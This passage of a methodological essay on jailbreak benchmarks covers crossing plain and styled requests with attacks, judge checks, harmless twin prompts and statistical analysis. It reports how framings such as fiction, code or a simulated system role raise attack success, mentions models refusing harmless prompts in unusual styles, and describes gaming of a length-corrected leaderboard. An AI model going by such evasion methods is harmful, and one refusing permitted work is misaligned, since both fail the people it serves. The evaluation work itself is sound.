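|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Model B | 10% | 12% | 40% | 42% |

A benchmark made up only of styled, attacked prompts would rank A as the weaker model, at 45% against 42%. On plain requests B is weaker, both without the attack (10% against 5%) and with it (40% against 30%). Subtracting one cell from another shows why:

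| Percentage points | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Style effect without attack | 25 − 5 = 20 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Style effect with attack | 45 − 30 = 15 | 42 − 40 = 2 |
| Attack strength on plain requests | 30 − 5 = 25 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Attack strength on styled requests | 45 − 25 = 20 | 42 − 12 = 30 |
| Interaction | 15 − 20 = −5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The interaction is the style effect with the attack minus the style effect without it. Subtracting the two attack strengths gives the same number. Model A's −5 means that style and attack together add 5 points less than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if some requests succeed with either one alone, because adding the other can't increase the number of successes among those requests.

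Because of the interaction, A's total rise from 5% to 45% can't be split uniquely between style and attack. Style accounts for 20 points if it is added first and 15 if it is added after the attack. Averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points for style and 22.5 for the attack, but that is only a convention. For model B, style adds 2 points and the attack adds 30 in either order. Benchmarks should publish all four rates and both attack strengths, because a unique split may not exist.

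*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used a much larger crossed design on models that accept images. It combined 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing the request, five kinds of image, and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or inside a picture), for a total of 16,320 prompts per model. Framing changed the ASR considerably, even for models that rarely failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average ASR of 9%, but the gap between its most and least successful framings was 32 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap was 91 points.

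However, the six framings included fiction, code and a simulated system role but no plain request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an everyday style from the strength of an attack. It had better controls for images. Images relevant to the request raised ASR by 8 to 13 points over no image, while blank, random and nature images raised it by about 2 points at most. In a text benchmark, a neutral paraphrase of each plain request would serve as a similar control.

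### Writing and checking the prompts

Designers should write the plain request first and then add one style pattern to it, using the same template for every request. Asking a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, as Panda and Rai did for one of their two sets of toned prompts, produces more natural wording but leaves the model more room to change the content.

Someone then has to check that both prompts in each pair still ask for the same thing. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses a model to rate how well a rewritten prompt keeps the original intent, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical), and to rate the rewritten prompt's harmfulness separately. The second rating is useful because a poem can keep the topic of a request while asking for something worse. But a single similarity score can easily miss a lost condition. A more reliable check would list the parts of each plain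 request, such as the subject, the action, any conditions and the kind of help wanted, and have a person look for each part in every version.

The plain requests also need to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had counted as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. If a style gets the model to answer an acceptable prompt it would otherwise refuse, the model's behaviour has arguably improved, but the benchmark would record a jailbreak.

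Every request should appear in every style. If the lists were mostly about drugs and the poems mostly about hate speech, a difference in their jailbreak success rates could come from either the style or the topic. But some combinations make little sense, and others change what the user wants, as when a request for instructions becomes a news story. Designers should exclude these combinations before testing any model, and calculate each style's effect only from requests that have both a plain and a styled version.

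Some attacks rewrite the prompt, so the benchmark should also check whether the style survives the attack. If an attack removes "create a list", the styled and plain versions become nearly the same prompt, so the measured style effect under attack will be close to zero. An attack that replaces the style with its own format doesn't fit the four cells, and its result should be reported under the combined effect of style and attack. Attacks that search for a successful prompt should run a new search on the styled version, with the same budget as for the plain version. Reusing a prompt found for the plain version would measure how well the attack transfers between styles.

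### Attempts, judges and harmless twins

All four versions should get the same number of attempts, including the two without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacks given the same number of answers can still differ in computation, because some also use helper models or long calculations to find a prompt. A fair comparison of attacks should therefore report this extra computation next to the ASR. Reporting ASR after one attempt and again after a larger fixed number would show how much of each result comes from repetition.

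The judge's error rate should be measured separately in each of the four cells. The judge should also record when the model misunderstood the request, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared instructions in text with instructions inside pictures. ASR was 50.7% for text and 40.6% for pictures, and the models misread or misinterpreted 0.4% of the text prompts and 4.1% of the picture prompts. Leaving out those failures narrowed the gap only from 10.1 points to 8.6, so they explained little of it.

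A model can also have a low ASR because it refuses everything in an unusual style. To detect this, the benchmark needs to pair each harmful request with a harmless one in similar wording and send both in the same four versions. For example, a request for a fraudulent invoice could be paired with a request for an ordinary one. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3% of harmful poems, but refuses 60% of harmless poems and only 2% of harmless plain requests. Its low ASR in verse is then weak evidence that it recognises harm.

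The twins also help to interpret attacks. If an attack puts a request into code and the model fails on both the harmful version and its twin, the model probably can't read the code. If the model answers the twin correctly but refuses the harmful request, it has probably understood both.

### Weighting styles by real use

To estimate how a model would respond to the harmful requests people send, designers can weight its ASR in each style, including the plain form, by that style's share of those requests. The invented example has only one style besides the plain form. If a share *w* of requests uses it, the rates without an attack are 5 + 20*w* for model A and 10 + 2*w* for model B. Which model is safer therefore depends partly on how often people write in that style. Model A is safer without the attack if fewer than 28% of requests are styled, and with the attack if fewer than 77% are.

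Good weights for the styles are hard to get. Records of ordinary conversations show how often people ask for lists or stories, but people who want something harmful may write differently. Developers could count styles among the requests that their safety filters flag, but this would miss any style that helps requests get past the filter. Each style's share probably also varies with the subject, since someone who wants disinformation is more likely to ask for a news story than someone who wants drugs. Designers should therefore publish the success rate for each style along with the average, so that others can apply different weights. They should also say how far the weights would have to change to reverse a ranking.

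For deliberate misuse, the highest ASR in any style is more informative. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, make a related argument about the settings of an attack. Papers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple and colleagues would add the average over all the settings tested, the share of requests that succeed under at least one of them, and a measure of how far the best result exceeds the average:

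$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

Across nine settings of an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request, the attack success rate (ASR) on Mistral-7B averaged 40%. The best setting reached 69%, and at least one setting succeeded on 88% of requests. Across 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model an invented code, the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 3%. The best setting reached 17%, and at least one succeeded on 43% of requests.

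Maple and colleagues accept that the best result shows what an attacker can achieve with one setting. But they argue that an attacker who tries several can succeed on more requests, and that a defender needs to know which ones. They add that fuller reporting takes little extra work, because researchers have usually run several settings already.

The same numbers would be useful for styles, but two of them need careful interpretation. The share of requests that succeed under at least one setting is a best-of-*K* score, so extra tries alone can raise it. Only 12 of the 36 settings worked on any request to Llama-3.1-8B. If each of the 12 had succeeded on a random selection of requests, together they would have succeeded on about 64% of requests, more than the 43% observed. A fair control would repeat the best setting as many times as there are settings. For styles, the control would repeat the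 plain request as many times as there are styles.

Averages and the sensitivity measure depend on which settings and styles the researchers chose to include. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 settings of the code attack never succeeded. Leaving them out would cut the sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.59 without any change in the attack. Similarly, adding a few styles that never work would lower an unweighted average over styles and make any model look safer.

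### Analysing the results

Because every request appears in all four versions, the analysis can compare each request with itself. Suppose that model B received 200 requests, of which 20 succeeded in plain form and 24 in styled form. If 14 succeeded in both, 6 succeeded only when plain and 10 only when styled. A paired test such as McNemar's uses just those 16 requests. With *b* and *c* for the two groups and *n* for the number of requests, the standard error of the difference is

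$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error of model B's style effect is 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 if the two sets of answers came from different requests. Even so, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about −2 to 6 points. The benchmark would need roughly 1,560 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Model A's 20-point effect would be obvious with 200.

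Interactions are harder to detect because they combine the random error of four rates. If success in one version of a request were independent of success in the others, detecting A's interaction of −5 with the same reliability would take about 2,200 requests. The real number is probably lower, because a request that fails in one version tends to fail in the rest. But a non-significant test on a small benchmark isn't enough to report "no interaction."

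Adding styles, paraphrases and attempts produces more answers, but answers to the same request are correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. If each of 200 requests gets 10 answers and the correlation between answers to the same request is 0.5, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. Wang and colleagues' 16,320 prompts per model likewise come from only 272 intents. The usual remedy is to resample by intent. The analyst draws 200 requests at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers to each one together, and recalculates every rate and difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each rate or difference gives its 95% confidence interval. The analyst should treat near-duplicate requests as a single request when resampling.

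A logistic model can combine all the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_m + \beta_m S + \gamma_m T + \delta_m ST + u_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that model *m* gives a harmful answer to request *i*. *S* is 1 for a styled request and 0 for a plain one, and *T* is 1 with the attack and 0 without it. The term α is the model's starting level, β its style effect, γ the attack strength, and δ the interaction between style and attack. The term *u* allows some requests to succeed more easily than others. Each model has its own β, γ and δ, so style and attack can affect models A and B differently. If there are several styles or attacks, each has its own set of terms.

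The model works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Leaving out *u* for simplicity, the invented rates give these values:

| The odds of success are multiplied by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Attack alone | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Extra factor when both are present | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Without the extra factor, the two separate effects would imply an ASR of 73% for model A on styled, attacked prompts, far above the actual 45%. Model B's factor is 0.89, although its interaction was zero in percentage points. Both results are correct, because effects that add up on one scale generally don't on the other. Researchers should therefore state the scale when they report an interaction. Percentage points are usually better for the main result, since they translate directly into numbers of harmful answers. The logistic model is more useful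 when some combinations are missing or when there are many styles and attacks. It needs regularization, because a cell with no successes would otherwise push a coefficient towards minus infinity.

### Precedents from general leaderboards

Two leaderboards that rank chatbots by the quality of their answers have already used regression to correct for style. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and reports how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that longer answers raised this win rate. The baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for detail.

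They fitted a logistic model with terms for the model, the difference in length and the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Xiao and colleagues used this corrected win rate in their tests of SafeStyle.

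The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was appropriately low at 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

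On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression used to calculate the scores. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can't fully separate the effect of length from that of quality.

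Style corrections depend on the setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In July 2025 it had begun giving less weight to pairings that appeared often, which made the scores fairer to rarely shown models but widened the confidence intervals. Weighting styles by real use would also widen confidence intervals if a common style had only a few prompts.

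Jailbreak benchmarks can measure the effect of style more directly than these leaderboards, because their designers write the prompts and can present every request in every style. This makes the comparison an experiment, and the regression only summarises its results. Jailbreak benchmarks shouldn't copy the leaderboards' adjustment for answer length, however. Refusals are usually short and harmful answers long, so holding length constant would remove part of the difference that ASR is supposed to measure.

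### Cost

A full design with 200 requests, six versions of each (one plain and five styled), four attack conditions (three attacks and no attack), and five attempts per combination requires 200 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 24,000 answers per model. Adding a harmless twin of each request doubles that. Checking the judge may well cost more than generating the answers, since 100 human labels for each of the 24 combinations of style and attack condition would mean 2,400 labels per model.

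A smaller benchmark can still be enough to answer the main questions. Each request could appear in its plain form and in one randomly chosen style, with and without one attack, which takes 800 answers for 200 requests. That is enough to detect a large average effect of style, but with five styles, each would have just 40 requests, too few to estimate its effect precisely. For routine checks, Wang and colleagues offer a light version of their benchmark, with a sample of prompts that still covers every kind of harm, framing and image.

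Existing benchmarks could adopt this design with less work, because many of their prompts already have a style and only the plain versions are missing. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, running a plain version of all 264 prompts once without an attack and once with each of the 11 attacks would add about 3,200 answers per model.

### When developers train on the published styles

Publishing a benchmark's styles lets others check it, but it also lets developers train models on those styles. A model might learn to refuse harmful requests in one published poem template and still answer them in other kinds of verse. Dubois and colleagues suspected something similar on AlpacaEval, that open models trained on preference ratings had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Consistent with this, those models lost the most from the length correction.

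Training a model on the published styles may also make it safer in other styles. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle kept models safe even in styles absent from the training data. If safety carries over in this way, a better score on the published styles reflects a real improvement, so training on them isn't necessarily cheating.

Designers can check whether a model has mostly learned the benchmark's public styles by keeping other styles private. They should draw up one pool of styles and divide it at random, so that the private ones are no harder on average. If a new version of a model lowers ASR from 25% to 8% on the public styles but only from 25% to 23% on the private ones, it has mostly learned the public styles. With only a handful of styles in each group, a small gap could be due to chance.

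When prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether they still ask for the same thing as the plain requests. An independent evaluator could hold the private styles and publish them after each round of testing, but someone would then have to write and check new ones for the next round.
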